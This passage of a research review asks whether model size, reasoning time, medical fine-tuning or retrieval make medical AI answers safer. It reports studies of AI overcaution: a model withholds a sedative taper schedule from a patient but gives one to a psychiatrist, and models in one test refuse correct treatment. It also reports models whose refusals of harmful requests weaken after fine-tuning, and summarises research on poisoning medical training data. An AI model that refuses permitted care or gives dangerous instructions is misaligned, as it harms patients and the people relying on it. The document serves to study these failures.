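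The larger models' advantage on these public exam questions does not seem to come from having memorised more of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the missing question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. On questions that only the larger model of a pair had answered correctly, the larger model's success rate at this task was on average 6.5 percentage points lower than usual, whereas memorisation would have made it higher.

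OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, is closer to ordinary medical advice. GPT-4.1 grades the replies against about 48,000 medical criteria and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for two models that anyone can download. The model with about 117 billion parameters scored 57.6%, and the one with about 21 billion scored 42.5%. Few other published comparisons isolate size as well as this one, because OpenAI released the models together and describes one method of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) for both.

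The best evidence so far on dangerous errors comes from the early version of NOHARM. GPT-4o mini and o4 mini, which OpenAI sold as small models, made severe errors far more often than GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells as a fast and cheap model, made them less often than GPT-5. Neither company publishes the models' sizes, so this comparison relies on product names as a guide to size.

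### How much each new generation adds

Models have improved greatly over several years. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test built from HealthBench's mental health conversations, reports scores of 0.176 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.624 for GPT-5.5, out of a maximum of 1. At the top, five models from four companies scored between 0.610 and 0.627, with no statistically reliable difference between them. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

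Results on HealthBench Professional, a companion test, are just as uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4, a gain of 1.9 points over three releases. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, so changing the set-up raised the score more than those releases did.

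For more recent models, the software company Vellum lists scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are adjusted for answer length, so they may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6, below its predecessor, Fable 5, which scored 60.9.

OpenAI also measures errors in actual use. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This measure covers billions of messages a week rather than a few hundred test cases, but monitoring for factual problems can miss errors of omission.

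HealthBench scores have a similar weakness as evidence about danger, because they combine marks for communication, following instructions, accuracy, use of context and completeness into one total. A model can therefore score higher by communicating better while still giving dangerous replies just as often.

### Small models that catch up

On HealthBench, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models scored slightly higher than o1, which OpenAI describes as significantly larger. In *HealthBench-Psych*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which a hospital can run on its own hardware, scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and more than twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

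Small models also differ greatly from one another. In the exam comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Qwen 3.5 9B answered 91.9% of the MedQA questions correctly, Ministral 8B 77.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 67.5%. Llama is about 20 months older than Qwen, which could explain much of the difference between them. But Ministral is nearly the same size as Qwen and only three months older, and it still scored more than 14 points lower, which leaves training and design details to explain the gap.

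More parameters do not always improve accuracy. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Qwen2.5 series on ten medical tests. Average accuracy rose from 51.3% with 7 billion parameters to 60.7% with 32 billion, then fell slightly to 60.1% with 72 billion. After they fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 medical questions with worked reasoning, it reached 68.2%, about eight percentage points above the untuned 72-billion-parameter model.

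There is less evidence on the safety of small models. *Truth, Trust, and Trouble* (Azeez, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on 1,077 true-or-false statements about anatomy, of which 210 raised safety issues. A reply counted as harmless if it did not endorse an unsafe statement. Mistral-7B, a general model, scored 0.81. BioMistral-7B-DARE, which is the same size but had further training on biomedical text, scored 0.90, and the medically tuned AlpaCare-13B scored 0.92. The difference between the two medical models is about four statements out of 210, so most of the improvement over Mistral-7B came without any increase in size.

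This only weakly supports the view that training matters more than size. AlpaCare and BioMistral were built on different base models and trained on different medical data, so the two-point difference does not isolate the effect of size either. All three models are old, and a true-or-false test cannot detect omissions. The paper also reports the models' honesty inconsistently, ranking AlpaCare below the other two in the introduction but above them in the results.

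Emergency departments are one place where small models would be useful. In 2023, Alberta's health service told its staff not to enter confidential information into unapproved AI programs such as ChatGPT, so *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models that could run locally. The nine general-purpose models, with at most about 9 billion parameters, scored between 26% and 64% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%. Gemma 2, one of the largest at 9 billion parameters, scored only 28%, although a score so close to guessing may reflect a poor match between the model and the test format. The study included no large model, so its results show how much the choice of a small model matters, but not whether any of them is good enough to replace a large one. It also tested the models only on exam questions and research abstracts, not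 on live emergency cases.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Different models often give the same wrong answer to hard questions. This suggests that limited size is not the main cause of their errors, because if it were, the models would be expected to fail on different questions, depending on what each one retained.

In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions, once in English and once in Turkish, to one model from each of five companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Half the questions were written for the study. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. Five questions had more than one wrong answer, and the wrong answers to each of these questions were all the same option.

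The two hardest questions drew five wrong answers each. One concerned a woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle disease that mainly affects boys. She has a 1/2 chance of being a carrier herself, but she also has three healthy sons. If she is a carrier, the chance of three healthy sons is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If she is not, it is practically 1. Her risk is therefore

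(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

and a model that gets this wrong could seriously mislead a family. The other question asked for the smallest human chromosome. The wrong answers all named chromosome 22, as older textbooks do, although sequencing has since shown that chromosome 21 is smaller.

The agreement is striking but rests on very little evidence. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the remaining three questions drew only two wrong answers each. Every model answered each question in two languages, so one model could have given both wrong answers. Five wrong answers must come from at least three models, so only the two hardest questions clearly show different companies' models failing in the same way.

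A larger set shows the same pattern. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Faulty or ambiguous answer keys explain some of this agreement. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the keys, it classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. For the rest, overlapping training text is a plausible cause, because a larger model trained on the same outdated textbook as a smaller one can learn the same outdated fact.

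Shared errors also limit how well a second model can catch the first one's mistakes. A majority vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3%.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A developer can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, without making it larger. A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation in total. Each step also becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. For example, a model working on the Duchenne question can write down the 1/8 and use it two lines later. Developers train models to do this by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding them when their reasoning ends in a correct answer.

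Huang and colleagues studied how far this helps in medicine. They started with about 196,000 medical questions and discarded those that either the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could already answer. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write solutions to the rest and kept the roughly 23,000 that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on either all of these solutions or a selection of 1,000, and varied the number of tokens each model could use for reasoning.

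Accuracy rose with the limit on reasoning tokens up to around 4,000, then levelled off and sometimes fell. Huang and colleagues also tried making the models reason for longer by replacing each stop marker with the word "Wait", which prompted them to check their work. This had helped with mathematics, but in medicine it did little and turned some right answers into wrong ones.

One such case involved a girl whose kidneys had joined at their lower ends before birth. The question was which artery would have stopped them from rising to their normal position. The model first gave the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When forced to reconsider, it stated something false about the anatomy and changed its answer. In another case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples wrote the longest reasoning of the three models but lacked the knowledge of which larger artery supplies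 a small one near the nose. The 32-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 23,000 examples had that knowledge and needed only a few steps.

These cases suggest why medicine differs from mathematics. A model can often find an algebra mistake by reworking the steps, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone which artery a vessel branches from. If the model lacks that fact or has it wrong, longer reasoning won't fix the problem. Larger models and more training examples helped more than longer reasoning did. With 1,000 training examples, increasing model size from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%. Training the smaller model on all 23,000 examples raised it to 60.3%.

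The two gpt-oss models allow a similar comparison on health conversations, because users can set their reasoning to low, medium or high. OpenAI reports these scores, in per cent:

| Test and model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 120b | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| HealthBench, 20b | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, 120b | 22.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| HealthBench Hard, 20b | 9.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
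| HealthBench Consensus, 120b | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus, 20b | 84.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

On the full test, the larger model at its lowest reasoning setting outscored the smaller one at its highest by more than 10 points. Longer reasoning added 4.6 points to the larger model's score and 2.1 to the smaller one's. On a mathematics competition, the same change raised the smaller model's score from 37.1% to 91.7%. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only material that several physicians validated, both models scored slightly lower with high reasoning than with low. These drops do not suggest that more reasoning makes the advice safer.

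Newer models may depend even less on long reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model it offers to free users, does about as well on the company's hardest health tests as its leading models that reason at length. OpenAI does not give the models' sizes.

Another way to use more computation is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This removes only errors that vary between attempts, and Wind and colleagues found that high-risk wrong answers were nearly as consistent as correct ones.

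### Newer, larger or better trained?

A company's newest model may have more parameters than its last one, but it has usually also had different training text and post-training, and it may reason for longer. If it scores higher on health benchmarks, any of these changes could be the cause. Many companies keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders often cannot check whether the new model is larger.

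This confound affects the 8.7-point lead that Nananukul and Kejriwal found for larger models. They say training is roughly constant within each pair, but three of the six pairs mix model generations. Their scores allow a rough check because they tested an additional, larger open model from each of OpenAI and Qwen. The leads below combine all four sets of questions.

| Smaller and larger model | Parameters (billions) | Time between releases | Lead of larger model (points) |
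|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 284 and 1,600 | same month | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and 35B | 9 and 35 | 1 month | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 21 and 117 | same month | 6.1 |
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 4 and 27 | same month | 6.6 |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 8 and 675 | same month | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9 and undisclosed | 3 months | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 and undisclosed | 11 months | 10.9 |
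| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 8 and 400 | 9 months | 18.7 |

The average lead is 4.9 points in the five pairs whose models come from the same generation and 11.7 points in the three that mix generations. Size still seems to matter, because the Mistral pair has both the largest size ratio (about 84 to 1) and the largest lead of the five same-generation pairs. But the Llama pair, which mixes generations, has a much larger lead than the Mistral pair despite a smaller size ratio, which suggests that a good part of its lead comes from the newer generation. Eight pairs from six providers are too few for a precise estimate.

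"Larger" is ambiguous because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Qwen 3.5 35B uses about 3 billion per token, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter model in the same series. The larger gpt-oss model has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller one but uses only 5.1 billion per token, compared with 3.6 billion. Its 15-point lead on HealthBench is therefore probably due more to its greater capacity to store knowledge than to the extra computation per token.

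Researchers would need at least four models to separate the effect of size from that of newer training methods: a small and a large one trained with the old methods, and the same two sizes trained with the new ones. Suppose the small old model makes 20 severe errors per 100 cases and the large new one makes 10. If the small new model also makes 10, training explains the whole improvement. If the small new model still makes 20 and the large old model makes 10, size explains it. Companies' announcements usually compare only the old product with the new one, so they can't show which explanation is right.

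All four models should answer the same open-ended patient cases, and specialists should count severe omissions and harmful recommendations separately. Each model should get the same instructions and similar limits on answer length, since longer answers tend to include more of the needed actions. The comparison should also control for reasoning effort. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* plots scores at several levels of effort, and comparing whole curves in this way prevents readers from mistaking a small model on a high setting for a better-trained one.

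Researchers would also have to decide whether to train the smaller and larger models on identical text. Doing so would isolate the effect of size, but developers often give larger models more text because those models can store more of it. An experiment that copies this practice would show what a hospital gains from choosing the larger product, but not how much of the gain comes from size alone.

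Training four models for this purpose would be expensive. A cheaper experiment could run several sizes of one open series, such as Qwen or gpt-oss, on NOHARM's cases, so that the models would at least be from the same generation. Wind and colleagues ran a related test of 34 models on radiology questions, but those models differ in much more than size. NOHARM's 100 cases would be enough to detect only large differences. By the usual statistical standards, 100 cases per model are about enough to distinguish a severe error rate of 25% from one of 10%. Distinguishing 12% from 8% takes nearly 900 cases per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same cases.

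## Does more medical training data make models more reliable?

A hospital that cannot run a larger model can choose from many small ones with extra medical training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that a medical version usually follows each more capable general model.

"More medical data" can mean a larger amount of text, text of higher quality, or text that better fits the patients and records the model will meet. The training method matters too, because it determines which behaviour the data reinforces. Improving one of these can worsen another. For example, adding a million journal articles increases the amount of data but can make it less like ward notes, which use abbreviations and half-sentences.

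### How medical adaptation works

To adapt a general model to medicine, many developers first continue its pretraining on medical text. For Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2, that text consisted of clinical guidelines and research articles from the PubMed database.

Developers may then fine-tune the model on medical questions with worked answers. They can update every parameter, or save computing power with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

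A general chat model has usually learned to refuse dangerous requests before it is trained on medical data. Medical training changes the parameters that this behaviour depends on. The training examples typically show a question followed by a full answer, so each adjustment favours answering over refusing.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Researchers often describe the loss of safety training as catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems and computer code. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) reports the same problem in medical models that process images as well as text.

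A more recent experiment suggests that the models do not forget what is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They trained a simple classifier on only the original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

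The classifier worked as well as before at the last token of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The information about harm was still present, but it was less connected to how the answer began. Cao and colleagues do not claim that this change causes the weaker refusals.

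The type of training data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 percentage points in harmful compliance. Training on the same number of MedQA exam questions raised harmful compliance by less than 4 points in every model, so medical content alone is not enough to weaken refusals. But medical models are rarely trained only on exam questions. Jeong and colleagues report that the training sources of several include general chat and question-and-answer data, which are similar to Alpaca.

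Developers can mix safety examples into the medical data, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many of these examples made models refuse harmless questions. In a hospital, such a model could refuse to discuss an overdose with the doctor treating it.

### Medical models against the models they came from

Jeong and colleagues reviewed how the developers of nine medical models had tested them. Three had not compared their medical model with the general model it came from, and none had checked whether the gain could be due to chance. Using one fixed prompt for every model can also exaggerate a gain, because a wording that suits the medical model may not suit the general one.

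The first version of *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. It used the best prompt for each model and tested for statistical significance, to correct for the effects of prompt choice and chance. On various exam-style questions, the medical model did better than its general counterpart in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

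The extended version added questions about real clinical notes, on which the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. A likely reason is that many of them had learned mainly from PubMed articles, which differ from clinical notes. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the test's own training questions gave the medical models an average lead of 1.6% on knowledge questions, but no significant lead on questions about notes.

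Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, chose recent cases and newly built tests that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training. The results for one large pair, in per cent, show how similar exam scores can hide a loss elsewhere:

| Test | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B (medical version) |
|---|---|---|
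| Difficult cases from JAMA | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Recognising that a record lacks the requested information | 91.7 | 62.9 |
| Giving diagnosis codes that exist | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The third row matters most for safety, because a model that does not detect a missing kidney test may recommend an antibiotic as if the result had been normal.

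The small version of OpenBioLLM did far worse, scoring 17.9% on the JAMA cases against 57.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That comparison is less fair because, according to Jeong and colleagues, the small OpenBioLLM was built from the plain Llama-3-8B, not the chat version that Dorfner and colleagues compared it with. It may therefore have had less training in following instructions. There were also clear gains, such as Med42-70B's score of 56.5% on the *New England Journal* cases, against 43.5% for the chat version of its base model.

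All of these models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally improved accuracy on medical tests. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that Google's MedGemma 4B scored 6.8 percentage points higher than the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B.

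*MedMeta* (2026) suggests that the gains from medical training come mainly from better recall of facts, which matters less when a model is given the facts. The study tested how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. AI judges rated MedGemma above Gemma, the general model it is based on, when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when both received source material.

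Even recall does not always improve with medical training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. The paper traced the problem to excessive weight on a few jargon-sensitive parts of the network rather than to lost knowledge.

### More examples or better-fitting ones?

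Few experiments change only the amount of data. The closest is Huang and colleagues' study of medical reasoning, in which increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 23,000 improved a small model's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) tested two health chatbots for African settings. Fine-tuning on more than 36,000 examples raised the overall score for maternal health advice from 4.07 to 4.27, while fine-tuning on more than 9,000 examples lowered the score for vaccination advice from 4.25 to 4.03. The amount of data may not explain this difference, because the subjects also differed and the general model started from a higher score on vaccination. Clinicians also showed no significant preference between the fine-tuned and general models for vaccination advice.

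The evidence is somewhat better for medical training data that fits what a model lacks. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of models with about 7 billion parameters on German medical text from the web. After this training, one group of the models won about 3.5 times as many head-to-head comparisons against a general model with 24 billion parameters as it had before. However, the adapted models sometimes mixed languages and became wordier. German medical text is scarce, so the training probably supplied something the models lacked, whereas English-language models have usually been trained on a lot of medical text already.

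### Medical fine-tuning and dangerous requests

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical models are safer when someone tries to misuse them. Its benchmark, MEDHARM, has 1,100 requests, 110 in each of ten categories such as deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and harm to a pregnancy. About 40% are framed as professional or forensic requests to make them look legitimate. A good reply withholds the dangerous details and offers safe guidance. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and its decisions on whether a reply was unsafe matched those of human reviewers for 91% of a sample.

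Three medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B had very different results:

| Starting model | Unsafe replies before (%) | Medical model | Unsafe replies after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 1.6 | UltraMedical | 61.2 |
| Chat version | 1.6 | Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 |
| Plain version, without safety training | 59.7 | Aloe-Beta | 23.9 |

The share of UltraMedical's replies with concrete instructions that someone intending harm could use also rose, from 1.5% to 47.5%. Medical-Finetuned started from the same chat model and lost little of its safety, so the loss depends on how developers adapt the model.

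Li and colleagues present Aloe-Beta as the exception that became safer, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. Those examples probably helped. But the ordinary chat model, which is the alternative a hospital would consider, gave unsafe replies far less often than Aloe-Beta.

The result for UltraMedical did not carry over to another test, in which it was safer than its general counterpart. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as giving one patient another patient's medication. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer, and there was no significant difference overall.

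One possible reason is that the Llama models had plenty of room to improve, whereas the chat model in MEDHARM had almost none. All the Llama models complied with more than 60% of the robot instructions. The robot test also required commands in a fixed format, and safety training may not carry over well to such formats.

Medical models' low scores on JMedEthicBench are further evidence that medical training does not reliably make models harder to misuse. However, none of these tests measures how models perform in ordinary care.

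### What clinician-checked training data added

Careful data selection worked better in SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model based on the general model Qwen3-32B. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026, *SafeMed-R1*) started with 362,130 medical questions with written-out reasoning. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties scored the material on accuracy, reasoning, completeness, terminology and clinical value. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, also tried each question up to five times, and a panel reviewed the 6.4% that it never answered correctly. In the end, 311,088 items remained.

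The team fine-tuned the model on this material together with safety and ethics examples. They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical exams (%) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MedSafety | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
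| MedSafetyBench (lower is safer) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Safety scores rose sharply while exam accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if the safety examples taught the model how to behave but added little medical knowledge. But the largest gains were on MedSafety and MedEthics, which the team built around the same kinds of risk as its training data. The model also improved on MedSafetyBench, a test from other researchers.

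SafeMed-R1 also did well against five junior doctors on 30 invented cases involving medication hazards. Senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated its answers about as correct as the doctors' and higher on medication safety. The comparison did not include the original Qwen3-32B, so the result cannot show how much the training contributed.

The experiment also did not isolate the value of the physicians' checks, which would have required training a second model on the unchecked version of the same data. The checks were probably quick, because at least two clinicians had to approve each remaining item and each physician averaged nearly 3,900 approvals in two months. About 95% of the items scored only 1 out of 2 for completeness in these checks, and a model trained on incomplete answers may well make errors of omission.

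### A few bad examples among millions

Someone could also corrupt training data deliberately, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 altered examples can compromise a medical AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

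The number of altered examples mattered, not their share of the data, so adding millions of good examples does not reduce the effect of the bad ones. Abtahi illustrates this with a radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because 250 of its million training images were altered. The paper's scenarios are all hypothetical. They are a reason to record where training data came from, but they do not show that poisoning explains the errors of current systems.

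### How health records mislead a model

Health records describe real patients, but staff write them to treat those patients and bill for care, so a model trained on them can learn misleading patterns.

Billing codes are one cause. A code can record a condition that a doctor only suspected or an old problem carried over from an earlier visit, while a condition that didn't affect the bill may have no code. A model that treats codes as diagnoses therefore learns billing habits along with medicine. Codes are also hard to work out from the notes. When Dorfner and colleagues asked models to assign codes to hospital discharge summaries, the best model's exact-match score was about 20 out of 100.

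Missing context causes subtler mistakes. Suppose the family doctor of the woman on warfarin phones the laboratory, learns that her kidneys work well and prescribes nitrofurantoin. If the record contains only the infection and the prescription, a model trained on it learns to recommend the drug without the kidney check that made it safe. If the doctor forgets the head scan and she is treated for a bleed at a different hospital, the first clinic's record shows no complication, so the dangerous plan looks successful.

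Treatment can also hide a patient's risk in the training data. If a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, those patients may die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these outcomes could treat asthma as a sign of lower risk and recommend less care for patients with asthma, even though they need more.

Even accurate records from one hospital may not represent the patients at another. Suppose a warning system detects 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a specialist hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones. In a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 have it, the same system raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct falls from two in three to one in seven. Differences between the training data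 and the patients a system is used on, known as distribution shift, can also affect how well it detects the disease. The Epic sepsis model, a warning system in many American hospitals, had disappointing results in outside tests.

Medical knowledge also changes. Old guidelines stay in the training text after doctors have abandoned them, and they may outnumber the new ones. Adding more text would not help if most of it repeated the old advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test for this problem that pairs current recommendations with artificial outdated versions.

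### Why small studies report high accuracy

In published studies of models that predict disease, reported accuracy falls as datasets grow, according to *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, a Scientific American article by Visar Berisha and Julie Liss of Arizona State University. One would expect reported accuracy to rise with more training data.

They give two reasons. The first is data leakage. Researchers are supposed to set some patients' data aside and test the model on it only once, at the end. If they adjust the model after seeing the results, they are partly fitting it to the test data. The second is publication bias. Journals are more likely to accept impressive results, and researchers may never submit the others.

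Both problems are worse in small studies because chance affects their results more. Suppose 20 teams build models that are all truly 75% accurate, and each team tests its model on 50 patients. Chance would typically move a result by about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would score about 86% on average. If only that team published, the reported accuracy would be about 11 points too high. With 5,000 patients per team, the best result would be about 76%.

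Claims that medical adaptation improves a model need external validation. A developer who tries many versions and reports the best score on a small public test can announce an improvement that disappears in a fair comparison.

### How training can favour silence or needless treatment

A model may be able to give the right advice and still withhold it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient with ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. In all five replies, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

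All five models in the comparison left more out of their replies to patients than to doctors. According to an independent AI judge, the average difference was 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two versions of each question also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's identity may not explain the whole gap. But training on more medical text would not fix an omission when the model already has the information.

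Gringras suggests that training penalises harmful statements much more heavily than harmful silence. Suppose a model loses 10 points for a harmful statement and 1 for leaving out needed advice. A full answer with a 15% chance of containing a harmful statement loses 1.5 points on average, so training favours silence. If the model loses 5 points for the omission, training favours the full answer. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Gringras expected a larger gap in models with more safety training and did not find one, although five models are too few to rule one out.

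*ClinAuth* tests whether models fail to stop harmful treatment and whether they block correct treatment. In its simulated hospital, a senior physician proposes a treatment, and a model that controls access to the patient's electronic record must decide whether to allow the treatment. Across 20,000 simulations, leading models allowed fatal errors in 37.33% of harmful cases and refused correct treatment in 17.08% of control cases.

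The paper associates silence with two training methods, direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation. The first trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The second compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Both can teach a model to avoid conflict by agreeing. The paper associates the other error, needless intervention, with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback.

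The overall error rates cannot confirm these links because they combine results from models that probably went through several kinds of training. SafeMed-R1's safety scores improved after its developers trained it using group relative policy optimisation with a scoring program that rewarded ethical medical answers. Which answers are rewarded may therefore matter more than which algorithm is used.

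*RealICU* (2026) found that AI models for intensive care often recognised part of a syndrome, then recommended the full set of treatments without first ruling out reasons not to give them. Systems that included more of the recommended actions also made more harmful suggestions. Training a model only to omit fewer recommended actions could therefore lead it to suggest more harmful ones.

### Which aspect of the data matters most

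The evidence is strongest for the effect of the training method, including the behaviour the examples teach. Cao and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and found that training on general instructions weakened refusals, while training on exam questions did not. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same three instruction datasets, once with LoRA and once by retraining every parameter. The LoRA versions complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, and the fully retrained versions complied with 54% to 84%. These results concern refusals, and the evidence that training methods cause clinical omissions is much weaker.

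Poor fit is the next best supported explanation, mainly because medical models did worse on clinical notes than their training on medical articles would suggest. Data quality probably matters too, but SafeMed-R1 changed the quality, subject matter and training method together, so the effect of quality alone is unclear. The case for adding more medical text is the weakest, at least for English-language models already trained on a lot of it. A hospital considering a medical model should first compare it with the general model it was built from, using the hospital's own notes and counting dangerous errors as well as correct answers.

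## Do retrieval, tools and teams of models make answers safer?

A hospital can also keep its model and change the system around it. Clinical products such as OpenEvidence and Doximity Ask combine a language model with a search engine for medical literature. Some add drug databases, calculators or other models that check the first one's output.

A fair test of whether design explains the differences in safety would keep the model fixed and change only the set-up. However, most of the published evidence comes from comparisons of finished products, which differ in much more than their design.

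### One question through a retrieval system

A RAG system writes a query, searches a collection of documents, ranks the results, adds the best passages to the model's input, generates an answer and attaches citations. Suppose the family doctor of the woman on warfarin pastes her note into such a system and asks for a plan.

The note is too long to search with, so a model condenses it, perhaps to "antibiotic for urinary infection in older patient taking warfarin". That is a fair summary of most of the note, but it leaves out the fall and the headache, so every document the system finds will be about infections. The model may still see the full note when it answers, but nothing in the retrieved text will give it a reason to recommend a head scan.

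Many systems search by meaning. They convert the query and every stored passage into long lists of numbers and compare the lists using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A score near 1 means that two texts are about similar things, but they may still disagree. For example, "safe with warfarin" and "unsafe with warfarin" can score almost equally well. Searching by exact words can miss synonyms, so a search for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would miss a British guideline that uses the drug's other name, co-trimoxazole.

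A search may return fifty passages, which the system ranks so that it can give the model the top five. A large trial of antibiotics in healthy young women matches "urinary infection" closely and could push a short warning about warfarin into sixth place, so the model would not receive it. The passages the model does receive may lack important context, because systems usually cut documents into short pieces. A badly placed cut can separate "nitrofurantoin for five days" from the next sentence, which restricts the drug to patients whose kidneys work reasonably well.

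Even when the model is given the right passages, it may instead write what was common in its training text, or apply a correct passage to the wrong patient. The woman's note has no recent kidney result. Medical journals don't contain her results, so the system would have to search her records or ask the doctor.

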